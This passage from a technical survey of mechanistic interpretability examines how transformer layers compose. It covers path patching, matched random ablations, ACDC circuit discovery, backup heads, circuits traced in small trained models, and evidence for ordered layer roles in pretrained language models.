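In the version of induction that uses stored positions, changing the query route would have the largest effect. Path patching can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that make the same predictions.

Testing whole components can make a circuit look much better than testing its connections does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two on a core of connections that recurred across word frequencies. Accuracy was 12–62%, depending on the model, when the researchers kept only those connections, and 51–99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. A claim about composition concerns a particular connection, so researchers who test whole components could mistake the effects of other connections for the effect of that one.

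### Removing paths by length

Cutting connections one at a time could miss many small effects that add up. Elhage and colleagues developed a procedure that removes all V-composition at once and then restores it in stages, according to how many heads each path passes through.

One procedure for detecting composition first runs the model normally and saves every attention pattern. All later runs force the heads to use these saved patterns. The second run saves each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path from the embedding to the logits remains. The third run saves the heads' new outputs but adds those from the second run to the stream, which gives every path through at most one head. The fourth run adds the outputs saved in the third, which also allows paths through two heads.

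The earlier example of two linear layers, treated here as heads, illustrates this. The stream starts at 1, the first head doubles its input, and the second triples its input.

| Run | First head adds | Second head receives | Second head computes | Second head adds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The last two runs differ by 6, which is the contribution of the path through both heads. In a real model, researchers compare prediction loss instead of the final value.

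The number of runs grows much more slowly than the number of paths. An attention-only model with ten layers of 12 heads has about 138 billion paths, but the procedure needs 12 runs.

This procedure produced the earlier finding that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model. Splitting the single-head paths by layer suggested that the second-layer heads mattered most.

The second layer may still have depended on the first, because the saved patterns preserve Q- and K-composition in every run. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the procedure could isolate those two kinds as well. Without such a variant, a model whose main ability depends on K-composition can look almost like a sum of separate heads.

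### Matched random controls

Removing several heads can damage a model even if they don't belong to the proposed circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) therefore compares each ablation with a random one that removes the same number of heads from the same layers but avoids the heads in the circuit. It also compares each ablation with one that removes all the heads in those layers, which shows how large the effect could be.

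One experiment used an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Some of the training texts contained a code word that the model had to produce later in the text. Xu selected four first-layer heads whose outputs had become much more varied as the model learned this task.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the code word | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
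| The four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The control heads mattered nearly as much as the selected heads for ordinary text, but removing them did not reduce accuracy on the code word. This is strong evidence that the selected heads have a specific role. It is not evidence that they compose with each other, which heads in the same layer cannot do.

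A single matched random set can be misleading, so researchers need several to judge how unusual a proposed circuit's effect is. In a later check on Pythia-1B, removing one such set raised accuracy on an induction test from about 4% to 36%. Removing each of eight other sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, with an average of 8%.

A control for a claim that two heads compose has to cut the same kind of connection. For example, after cutting the path from one head's output to a later head's keys, researchers could cut the same kind of path between other heads in those two layers and compare the effects.

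### Different circuits with the same function

Automated methods can search for circuits without a hypothesis about particular heads. ACDC, the main method in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tests each connection in turn by replacing its value with a resampled one. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection and continues with the smaller circuit.

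The researchers ran ACDC on the copying task with four ranges of word frequency and a mixed condition. They ran each search three times, with new prompts each time, in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different frequencies differed in structure. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different conditions shared on average only 37% of their combined connections.

To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that appeared in all five. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition the connections came from and by 73 points in the others, so the connections were almost equally useful for all word frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

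Much of the variation came from the search itself. Two Pythia-1.4B circuits from the same condition shared only 39% of their connections, hardly more than circuits from different conditions. If several routes can do the same job, small differences between prompts can determine which one ACDC removes first. The others then become necessary and stay in the circuit. The two-step copying mechanism was more stable, and 85–100% of it was in the core shared by all conditions.

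The researchers built a positive control, because finding no functional difference would mean little if the method could not detect one. They trained ten small transformers from scratch, each with four layers, four heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model which of two rules to apply. One rule was to find an earlier copy of the last token and give the token that followed it, as in induction. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

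Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads from layers after the first damaged copying but not recall, while removing the MLPs from the same layers did the opposite. ACDC then found circuits that overlapped by 79% within a rule and 21% between rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the same tests could detect a real difference in function.

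The control is limited because its two mechanisms were unusually easy to separate. The researchers also did not know the true connections in advance, so they could not check whether ACDC had found them. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all token positions together, so it could overlook two mechanisms that use the same connection at different positions.

A connection missing from a discovered circuit may still be active in the full model. Two circuits with different connections can also perform the same sequence of steps.

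### Backup components

Redundancy can also make a real dependence look unimportant. Suppose head A gives a later head C the information it needs, and C adds 10 to the correct logit. Head B supplies the same information, but only when A's output is missing. Removing either A or B alone leaves C's contribution at 10, but removing both reduces it to 0.

Single ablations can underestimate a group's effect even when no other component switches on to compensate. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing the four selected heads one at a time reduced accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, which add up to 37. Removing all four together reduced it by 69 points.

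Researchers can reveal a backup by removing both routes, or by removing A while holding B at its normal output. In the example, B normally contributes nothing, so if it is held there, C no longer receives the information once A is removed. This shows that C used A's output in the normal run.

Evidence that a model normally composes its layers to produce a behaviour does not establish that the behaviour needs composition. If the model has a backup component that also works by feeding a later layer, the behaviour needs one of two composed routes. But if the backup writes the answer directly from the token embeddings, the model can produce the same answer without composition. Researchers have to trace the backup's inputs as well to tell these cases apart.

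### A set of tests for composition

No single test establishes both that two heads compose and that a behaviour depends on that composition. The table lists tests that together would make a strong case for K-composition, with the results to expect if the heads compose and if they contribute in parallel. The same tests work for Q- or V-composition when applied to the query or value instead of the key.

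| Test | If the heads compose | If they contribute in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the earlier head's output in the later head's key, with different content of the same length | The later head attends elsewhere and the behaviour fails | No change |
| Restore only this connection in a corrupted run where the rest of the circuit still works | The attention and the behaviour recover | No recovery |
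| Remove the earlier head's direct effect on the logits but keep its route to the later head | The behaviour survives | The earlier head's contribution disappears |
| Cut several matched random connections | Much smaller effects than cutting the proposed one | Effects similar to cutting the proposed one |
| Cut the connection while holding possible backups at their normal outputs | The behaviour fails | No change |
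| Remove the backup routes as well, if they also pass through earlier layers | The behaviour fails without any composed route | The behaviour survives |

The prompts should be new and varied, because a connection that matters for one phrasing may not matter for another. Weight scores and probes can help researchers choose which connection and content to replace, but a low score or a failed probe should not rule out a connection.

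Xu found that removing previous-token heads almost eliminated induction in three larger models. This is partial evidence for the two-step circuit, because removing whole heads does not show that induction depends on their outputs reaching the induction heads' keys. Cutting only the connection from the previous-token heads to those keys would test this directly.

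## Composed circuits in small trained models

Researchers have traced several circuits in small models that do more than continue repeated text, but the evidence that the layers compose varies in strength. One study removed the routes between two layers, another edited the information passing between layers, and a third relied mainly on weights and on changes during training. The simplest of the three tasks can also be solved in parallel, without composition, so it shows when a model does or doesn't compose.

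### One task, two solutions

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* simplifies the task of working out whether John or Mary receives the drink. The input is three names followed by an end marker, and at the marker the model has to output the name that occurs only once. The answer is "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary". The six names used allow 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model can handle new cases.

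The models have no MLPs or normalization, and their residual stream has only 8 dimensions. A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about 50%. A head that copies names tends to raise the repeated name's score at least as much as the other's. A head that suppressed names would lower the repeated name's score most, but the four names missing from the prompt would then score highest.

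With two heads in the same layer, the model was right every time, although it had no more parameters than before. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's output was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. In a simplified version for "John Mary John", the first head raises both names and the second lowers whichever name comes third:

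| | Mary | John | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Neither head uses the other's result, so this is a parallel solution.

The second head in the trained model was less tidy. On average, it attended to the third name and to whichever of the first two occurred only once. This average does not show that the head detected the repetition, because a first-layer head at the end marker scores each name only by its identity and position, so the ratio between its attention to the first two names must be the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary".

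Averages over many sequences can hide this. Suppose the exponentiated attention score is 4 for "John" and 1 for "Mary" at every position. The head spreads its attention 44%, 11% and 44% over "John Mary John", and 17%, 67% and 17% over "Mary John Mary". On average across the two sequences, the right name, which occurs once, gets 39% and the first copy of the repeated name gets 31%, even though the head doesn't compare any names.

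The same paper also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. This model could have used the parallel solution, because a second-layer head can ignore the first layer's output, but training produced a composed one. At the third name, the first-layer head can compare that name with the first two, which it cannot do from the end marker. It attended more to the name that occurred only once, and the second-layer head could then collect the result.

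To find out which routes mattered, the experiment subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key or value input, one at a time.

| Route removed | Drop in accuracy | Sequences out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | about 100 points | 60 |
| Value | about 93 points | 56 |
| Key | about 27 points | 16 |

The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but these figures point to the query and value routes.

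Guessing among six names would give about 17% accuracy. The model scored 0%, so the subtraction must have pushed it towards wrong names as well as removing information. The result is still good evidence that the second layer depends on the first, but inserting the first layer's output from another prompt would better show which information the second layer uses.

The paper suggests that training finds a composed solution more easily than a parallel one, in which two heads write to separate parts of the residual stream. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how often a two-layer model would learn the parallel solution.

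### Applying a rule from the prompt

The next task gives the model a new rule in each prompt. Here is an example:

A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue pink

The question comes first. The last item shows that S outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue".

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a small encoder-decoder transformer solves this task. Its two-layer encoder reads the whole prompt, and its two-layer decoder writes the answer one colour at a time. The decoder's cross-attention heads take their queries from the answer so far and their keys and values from the encoder. Each attention block has eight heads, and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Some rules or colour assignments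 from training could recur in the test, but their combinations were new.

The table follows the circuit as it produces the first colour, "blue".

| Head | Where it attends | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast (encoder, layer 1) | From "B" in "B = blue" to "B" in the question | B is third in the question |
| Primitive-pairing (encoder, layer 2) | From "blue" to the "B" before it | The same position, third |
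| Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval (encoder, layer 2) | From the first "pink" in the rule to "D" and "S" | The positions of D and S, which together show that D is third in the rule |
| Scanner (decoder, layer 1) | From the start of the answer to the first "pink" in the rule | The position of D in the rule, third |
| Output (decoder, layer 2) | From the start of the answer to "blue" | The colour blue |

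The output head attends to "blue" because its query and the key at "blue" both contain "third". For the next colour, the scanner moves to "blue" in the rule. The symbol for this colour, B, is first in the rule, so the output head attends to the colour of the first symbol in the question, which is "red".

This circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The question-broadcast head feeds the value of the primitive-pairing head, which feeds the key of the output head. The two retrieval heads feed the scanner's value, and the scanner feeds the output head's query. The output head therefore compares two pieces of information that earlier heads wrote. The circuit stores a rule as a list of positions, so the same heads can apply it to any symbols and colours.

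Removing any single head from the model barely reduced its accuracy, which made the circuit harder to find. Tang and colleagues therefore kept only one head's contribution to the output head's key at a time and measured how well the output head still attended to the right colour. This method identifies heads that can do a job alone, even if others duplicate it. The method failed for the two retrieval heads because each supplies only half of what the model needs to work out a position in the rule. For these, they removed one head at a time instead.

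They then tested the explanation by editing the model's activations. They swapped the positions of A and B where the question-broadcast head reads its values, and held the output head's query fixed. If the explanation is right, "red" in the example should now carry "third", and the output head should attend to "red" instead of "blue". The output head's attention did move to the swapped colour, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such systematic effect.

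The same edit reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 76% and shifted the logits from the correct colours towards the swapped ones. An earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), showed the effect on attention but not on the model's answers.

The edit is strong evidence that the output head uses what the earlier heads write, because it replaces one valid position with another and moves attention in the predicted direction. It is weaker evidence that the model's answers need this route, since most answers stayed correct. Two other decoder heads also write colours to the output. They probably rely on earlier layers too, because they have to follow a rule that is new in each prompt, but the experiment did not trace their inputs.

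Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the function in each prompt from the model's activations, but the probes did no better than chance. This is consistent with a circuit that routes positions without representing each function separately, although a failed linear probe cannot rule out a more complicated representation.

The circuit can apply rules that the model never saw in training, but writing the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduces accuracy to chance. The function symbol was always second in training, and the model learned to rely on that.

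### Looking up variables before adding

A circuit can also compose a lookup with a calculation. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a transformer on sequences such as this one, with the padding left out:

c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =

The model has to look up the value of f, which is 17, and add 19 to get 36. Addition is modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58. There are 12 variables, and a sum can contain zero, one or two of them. Random padding between the assignments prevents the model from relying on fixed positions.

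The model has two layers with one attention head each, a 128-dimensional residual stream and a single MLP after the second head. At each assigned number, the first-layer head attends to the variable just before it and copies that variable's name, so the position of "17" also contains "f". At the equals sign, the same head attends to the two items in the sum and copies "f" to that position too.

The second-layer head at the equals sign then looks for a number with a matching name. If $v$ is the embedding of the variable in the sum and $u$ the embedding of the variable assigned to a number, the relevant part of the attention score is:

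$$(W^1_{OV}\, v)^{\top}\, W^2_{QK}\, (W^1_{OV}\, u)$$

In the trained model, this score is highest when $u$ and $v$ are the same variable. The match therefore depends on the first layer's output through both the query and the key. When the sum already contains a number, as with 19, the second-layer head attends directly to that number.

The MLP receives the sum of the two values that the second-layer head copies. To see how it could add them, consider one MLP neuron before its nonlinear function. For the numbers $n$ and $m$, its input is close to:

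$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta\right)$$

Here $k$ is the neuron's frequency, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Squaring this sum produces several terms, including a wave that depends only on $n + m$ and repeats every 59 steps. An idealised MLP that combines many such neurons gives a score of 2 to the correct answer and 1 to the double of each number. For 17 + 19, it gives 2 to 36 and 1 each to 34 and 38.

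To test the adding part alone, Exoo and colleagues skipped the lookup and gave the MLP the second-layer head's values for every pair of numbers. The MLP was right for 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs. In the full model, the vectors that reach the MLP are also very similar for the same two numbers, whether the prompt puts the numbers directly in the sum or assigns them to variables. The model therefore seems to use the same adding circuit in both cases.

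This separation helps explain how the model handles new combinations. The researchers removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The model still got 99.4% of the missing pairs right. Some variables also appeared in only one of the two places in the sum during training, and the model got 99.6% of sums right when those variables were in the other place.

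The evidence that the model needs the connection between its two attention layers is indirect, because the study did not cut that connection. Some of the evidence comes from the training history. In about the first 5,000 steps, the model learned to add numbers but not to look up variables. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply, as the second-layer head began to match each variable reliably with its assigned number.

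A later improvement gives a more specific clue. Until about step 14,500, the model still failed when the variable b was somewhere it had never appeared in training. The first-layer head attended too weakly to b at the equals sign, and the second-layer head did not find b's number. Over the next 1,500 steps, first-layer attention to b increased, the second layer began to find the right number, and the answers improved.

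These changes happened together, as the proposed circuit predicts, but other parts of the model were changing too. A direct test would be to replace the copied "f" with "a" at the equals sign. The second-layer head should then fetch 42 instead of 17, and the model should answer 2, since 42 + 19 is 61. Still, the architecture leaves few alternatives to this circuit. Without the first layer, the position of "17" contains nothing about f, so the second-layer head would have to select a number without information about which variable it belongs to.

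Exoo and colleagues also offer a theory of why training connects the two parts. They assume the first layer and the adding MLP already work, then calculate the first training step for the second layer's QK matrix on sums with one variable. The largest change strengthens the match between identical variables, because attending to the right number improves the MLP's answer. The result holds when the sequence length and the number of possible values are both much larger than the number of variables. The trained model used 12 variables and sequences of 16 tokens, so the theory gives a plausible reason for the connection but doesn't strictly apply to it.

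### Circuits that share parts

Models can reuse components for several tasks without running one task's circuit after another's. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for such reuse in an encoder-decoder transformer that edits strings. The model has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and about 58 million parameters. It learned ten operations, including these:

| Operation | Output for "A B C" |
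|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |
| Swap | C B A |
| Shift | B C A |

Reverse and swap differ on longer strings, where swap exchanges only the first and last items.

For each operation, the researchers searched for a small set of activations that would let the model do the task when they replaced all others with their averages. They treated each number in the output of an attention or MLP block separately. To check the method, they applied it to transformers built from short programs, whose circuits were known, and it found every active neuron.

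The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it was also in the other circuits. The repeat circuit could copy strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of their combined activations, while the circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared 36–42%, so related operations tended to share more parts. But circuits with a large overlap couldn't always do each other's tasks, and the reverse, swap and shift circuits did worse on each other's tasks than several other circuits did.

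Mondorf and colleagues then took the union of two circuits, which keeps an activation if either circuit contains it. On the echo task, the repeat circuit had 6% accuracy and the reverse circuit had 0%, but their union reached 78%. On the reverse task, the union of the swap and repeat circuits reached 56%, compared with 27% and 12% for the separate circuits.

These results are evidence of shared, reusable parts, but they do not show that one circuit passes its result to the other, because a union lists only the active parts and not the connections between them. Applying repeat and reverse to "A B C" gives "C B A C B A" in either order. Echo gives "A B C C", so the union did not gain echo by applying its two operations in sequence.

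Combining circuits can remove an ability that one of them had. The echo circuit reached 93% on echo, but its union with the reverse circuit, which contained every activation in the echo circuit, reached only 6%. Part of the reason may be that the researchers set the remaining activations to averages from the first circuit's task, in this case reverse. Adding the same number of other activations to the repeat circuit would help show how much of the 78% on echo depends on the reverse circuit in particular.

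### Seed, architecture and training data

The table compares how far the results depend on a particular random seed, model design and set of training examples.

| Study | Random seed | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* | No comparison of seeds | Parallel with two heads in one layer, composed with one head in each of two layers | One fixed format, with all 60 sequences in training |
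| Tang and colleagues | No comparison of seeds alone | Similar circuit in a second model with more layers and fewer heads per layer | Fails if the function symbol moves |
| Exoo and colleagues | A second run had similar phases at different times | One design, without an MLP in the first layer | Needs enough different sums and enough sums with variables |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Repeated searches found the same circuit in one trained model | One design | One set of string-editing tasks |

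The rule-applying circuit is the only one that researchers have also traced in a different architecture. Tang and colleagues' second model had three encoder and three decoder layers, with four heads per attention block instead of eight. They also trained it on harder problems, with up to five symbols per function and answers of up to 16 colours. It reached 96% accuracy and had heads for all the same roles, but one head performed both primitive pairing and primitive retrieval, so a role in the circuit doesn't always correspond to a separate head.

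In the addition task, changing the seed affected details of learning. Both of Exoo and colleagues' runs learned to handle some unseen arrangements late in training, but the variable that caused trouble was b in one run and k in the other. Mondorf and colleagues ran five searches with different seeds and found exactly the same circuit for placing one string before another, but all five searches examined the same trained model. A newly trained model might use different activations. The circuits also depended on the search method, with noticeably different circuits found when activations were replaced with zeros instead of averages.

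Training data can determine whether a circuit works on new examples. In the addition task, the model had to be trained on at least about a quarter of all number pairs to add the rest correctly. To handle sums with two variables, it needed roughly one such sum in training for every five without variables.

In the circuits for rules and for variables, as in induction heads, an earlier head adds a label to a token, and a later head uses that label to find the token. The label is the previous token in induction, a position in the question in the rule task, and a variable name in the addition task. In all three tasks, the connection between label and token can change with every prompt, so the model cannot store it in its weights.

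In the task with three names, however, the repeated name is always third, so the model can answer by adding and subtracting names from fixed positions instead of by composition. Which of the two solutions a model learns may depend on how its heads are arranged.

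## Functional hierarchy: ordered roles across layers

The circuits in the previous section link particular heads to solve particular tasks. Some researchers make the broader claim that whole layers do different jobs in a set order. A model has a functional hierarchy in this sense if its layers have different roles, the order of the roles matters, and later layers use what earlier ones produced.

Specialisation alone meets only the first condition. Suppose a model has to continue "Yesterday the keys". One layer responds to "Yesterday" by adding 3 to the logit of every past-tense verb, and another responds to "keys" by adding 3 to the logit of every plural verb. "Were" gets 6, while "was" and "are" get 3 each. The two layers have different roles, but both use only the token embeddings, so the prediction would be the same if they ran in the opposite order or in parallel.

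Examples from earlier sections meet other combinations of the conditions.

| Example | Different roles | Order matters | Later layer uses earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yesterday" and "keys" | Yes | No | No |
| One layer lengthens the vector, and normalization weakens the next layer's output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two layers each move a guess halfway to the right value | No | No | Yes |
| A previous-token head feeds an induction head | Yes | Yes | Yes |

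Swapping the layers in the third example changes nothing because they do the same job.

### Layers that follow a grammar's tree

A grammar with nested rules is a natural place to look for a functional hierarchy. The Random Hierarchy Model is an artificial grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with a group of new ones, until it reaches the tokens that the transformer receives. The rules come from a random draw. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* adds the constraint that no two symbols can produce the same group, so each sequence has only one possible tree. Here is a small version:

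| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| S | P Q, or Q P |
| P | k m, or m m |
| Q | m k, or k k |
| k | a b, or c a |
| m | b c, or a c |

One possible sequence develops like this:

| Level | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Start | S |
| 1 | P Q |
| 2 | k m m k |
| Tokens | a b b c b c a b |

Suppose a model receives the first seven tokens and has to predict the eighth. The last pair begins with "a", so it could be "a b", from k, or "a c", from m. The pair before it, "b c", comes from m, but the rules allow both m k and m m. To choose between them, the model has to work out that the first half, "a b b c", comes from k m and therefore from P. The second half must then come from Q, which allows m k but not m m, so the missing token is "b".

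A transformer would have a functional hierarchy if it identified the pairs in one layer and the halves in a later one. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for specialised layers in models trained on this kind of grammar. The models had up to six layers, four heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Causal models predicted each token from the ones before it, while masked models could use the tokens on both sides of a gap.

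Liu measured specialisation by how much a layer's attention varied with the relationship between tokens in the tree. For example, a layer that gives an average weight of 0.4 to tokens from the same pair and 0.1 to more distant relatives would score higher than one that gives 0.2 to both. The table shows the highest scores on two tests. One test combined known rules in new ways, and the other also changed the level of the tree at which some rules were much more common than others.

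| Model | Layer | New combinations | Changed rule frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | First | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Causal | Second | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Masked | Sixth | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Liu concludes that causal models concentrate the work in early layers and masked models in late ones, and that both perform about equally well when the rule frequencies change. But the two scores of 0.51 measure specialisation, not accuracy, so they don't support the claim about performance. The causal model's most specialised layer also differs between the tests, which is hard to reconcile with layers having fixed roles.

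Tokens from the same pair are also always next to each other, so a head that favours nearby tokens would attend to them more than to distant relatives and could get a high score without using the grammar. This problem matters most for the causal model's first layer, whose attention cannot depend on symbols computed by earlier layers.

The study links specialisation to generalisation by the timing of changes during training. The average score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 steps, while the models memorised training sequences. It then stayed roughly level until step 15,000, as they learned to handle new sequences of the same kind. Over the next 20,000 steps the models improved on the harder tests, but the causal model's average score fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 and the masked model's hardly changed. Liu suggests that the causal model was concentrating its specialisation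 in fewer layers. That is possible, but many other things change during training, and Liu acknowledges that establishing a cause would require intervening on the specialised layers. The study provides some evidence that layers have different roles, but it did not test whether the order of those roles matters or whether later layers use earlier layers' results.

Probes show in more detail the order in which information appears. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that transformers trained on grammars represent the hidden symbols of the parse tree, most clearly at the ends of phrases. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) examined how this information develops across layers, using a grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level.

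When every tree had the same shape, the layers of a three-layer model closely matched the levels of the grammar. Once the model had learned the lowest $k$ levels of rules, a linear probe after layer $k$ could make the best prediction possible from those levels.

The task is harder if a symbol can produce either two or three others. The tokens "a b c" could then be one group of three, or "a" could end one group and "b c" could be the next. The inside-outside algorithm is the standard way to resolve this. It first works up from short stretches of text, calculating which hidden symbols could have produced each one. It then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groups that only looked possible locally.

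In models with 6 and 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol that Parley examined became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last token improved over the second half of the layers. This fits the two passes of the algorithm. The 12-layer model learned at almost the same rate as the 6-layer model, and both used about half their layers to represent the symbol, so the deeper model seems to have spread the same work over more layers. In this account, a role belongs to a region of the model that can vary in its number of layers.

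Parley could not train a three-layer model to make the best possible predictions on trees of varying shape, and conjectures that at least four layers are necessary. This failure and the probe results suggest that layers have different roles in a consistent order. But without activation patching, it is unclear whether the second half of the model uses the symbol found in the middle.

### Choosing a function and applying it

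An earlier study, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), proposed a division of roles between attention and MLPs. The researchers trained models to apply a chain of up to five functions to six symbols. Suppose f adds 1 to each digit, and g multiplies each digit by 3 and keeps only the last digit of the result. If the prompt contains f, g and the digits 2 5 0 7 1 4, applying f gives 3 6 1 8 2 5, and applying g to that gives 9 8 3 4 6 5. In the step-by-step format the model writes both results, and in the direct format it writes only the second.

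The functions in the main experiments could be chained in 3,125 ways. In the step-by-step format, a 12-layer model trained on about 100 of these chains could apply nearly all the others. Ramesh and colleagues used the model's unembedding matrix to read its answer at different depths. Accuracy rose sharply after the MLPs in the last few layers and rarely after attention. In a one-layer model trained on the same task, attention at each step went mainly to the token naming the current function and the symbol to apply it to. The researchers concluded that attention selects the function and the MLP applies it.

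In the one-layer model, this arrangement comes close to meeting all three conditions. The MLP can receive the function's identity only through attention, which has to run first, but both roles are in the same layer. The step-by-step format never requires the model to apply two functions in a single pass, because the model writes down each result before starting the next. The rise in accuracy across the 12 layers therefore doesn't mean that successive layers applied successive functions.

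The direct format would require such a sequence, and models trained in that format failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the fixed order of layers is part of the reason. If a model applies f in layer 4 and g in layer 8, it can compute g after f but not f after g, unless it also learns a second copy of one function at another depth. However, this doesn't explain the failure they observed, because each function in that experiment had a fixed place in the chain, so a model could have learned every function once, in the right order. They also note that training may have led the models to memorise the chains in the training data.

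The model did generalise when answering directly if one function changed the symbols and the other rearranged them. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, it could apply the rest. But these two kinds of function give the same result in either order. For instance, reversing "2 5" and then adding 1 to each digit gives "6 3", as does adding 1 first. This success is not evidence that the model learned an ordered sequence of functions.

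### Stages in pretrained language models

Claims about ordered roles in larger models come mostly from measuring how activity changes with depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models go through four stages across their layers. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
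|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the text | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after the midpoint |
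| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and information that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the last layers |

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* later traced some aspects of the first stage from the weights alone, without running the model.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that stages can overlap. They averaged their measurements over many tokens, so individual tokens may follow different schedules. The evidence in the table comes mainly from observing what is active at each depth. It supports the first condition and a typical order but doesn't establish that prediction ensembling uses the results of feature engineering, though that is plausible.

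In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence as "guess-then-refine". They examined GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% in the final output. The model eventually replaced almost 80% of these early guesses, and almost all early guesses that were rare tokens.

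Frequent words are a sensible guess for a model that has not yet taken in much context. They are also the best guess for the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from whatever information the layer contains. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens was simply biased towards common tokens by greatly reducing how often the most common token influenced its training. Common tokens still dominated its early-layer predictions, which suggests that early layers contain little information about the final prediction. But the result doesn't show that later layers start from the guess "the" and correct it. They may instead build the prediction from other information in the stream.

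The depth at which a prediction appears also varies with the token, so the stages don't happen at the same layers for every prediction. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Part of this difference is expected because an early guess of "the" will be right whenever the final prediction is "the". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token factual answer appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

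The strongest evidence for ordered roles in this study comes from activation patching. In multiple-choice tasks, the answer options, such as A, B, C and D, usually became the top candidates in the first half of the model, and the model chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues copied the stream at the answer position from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer of a run in which the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

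The later layers could thus no longer collect the right set of options, so the order of this step matters. The content they received also determined which kind of answer they gave. This comes close to testing the third condition, but a late insertion might have carried a finished answer that the remaining layers only passed on. To rule this out, researchers could insert a set of options before the model has chosen between them and check whether the later layers still make the choice.

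### Skipping, swapping and replacing layers

Changing the layers tests whether a typical order is necessary. Lad and colleagues skipped individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining the models. When the changes were away from the first and last layers, predictions matched the original model's 72–95% of the time. Skipping or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but left most of them unchanged in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than skipping one.

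The first layer's role therefore must come first, perhaps because the layer works almost as an extension of the embedding. But the swaps in the middle are weak evidence about the order of the four stages, because each stage covers several layers and most swaps exchanged two layers within the same stage. A model could need all of feature engineering to come before prediction ensembling and still tolerate reordered layers within either stage.

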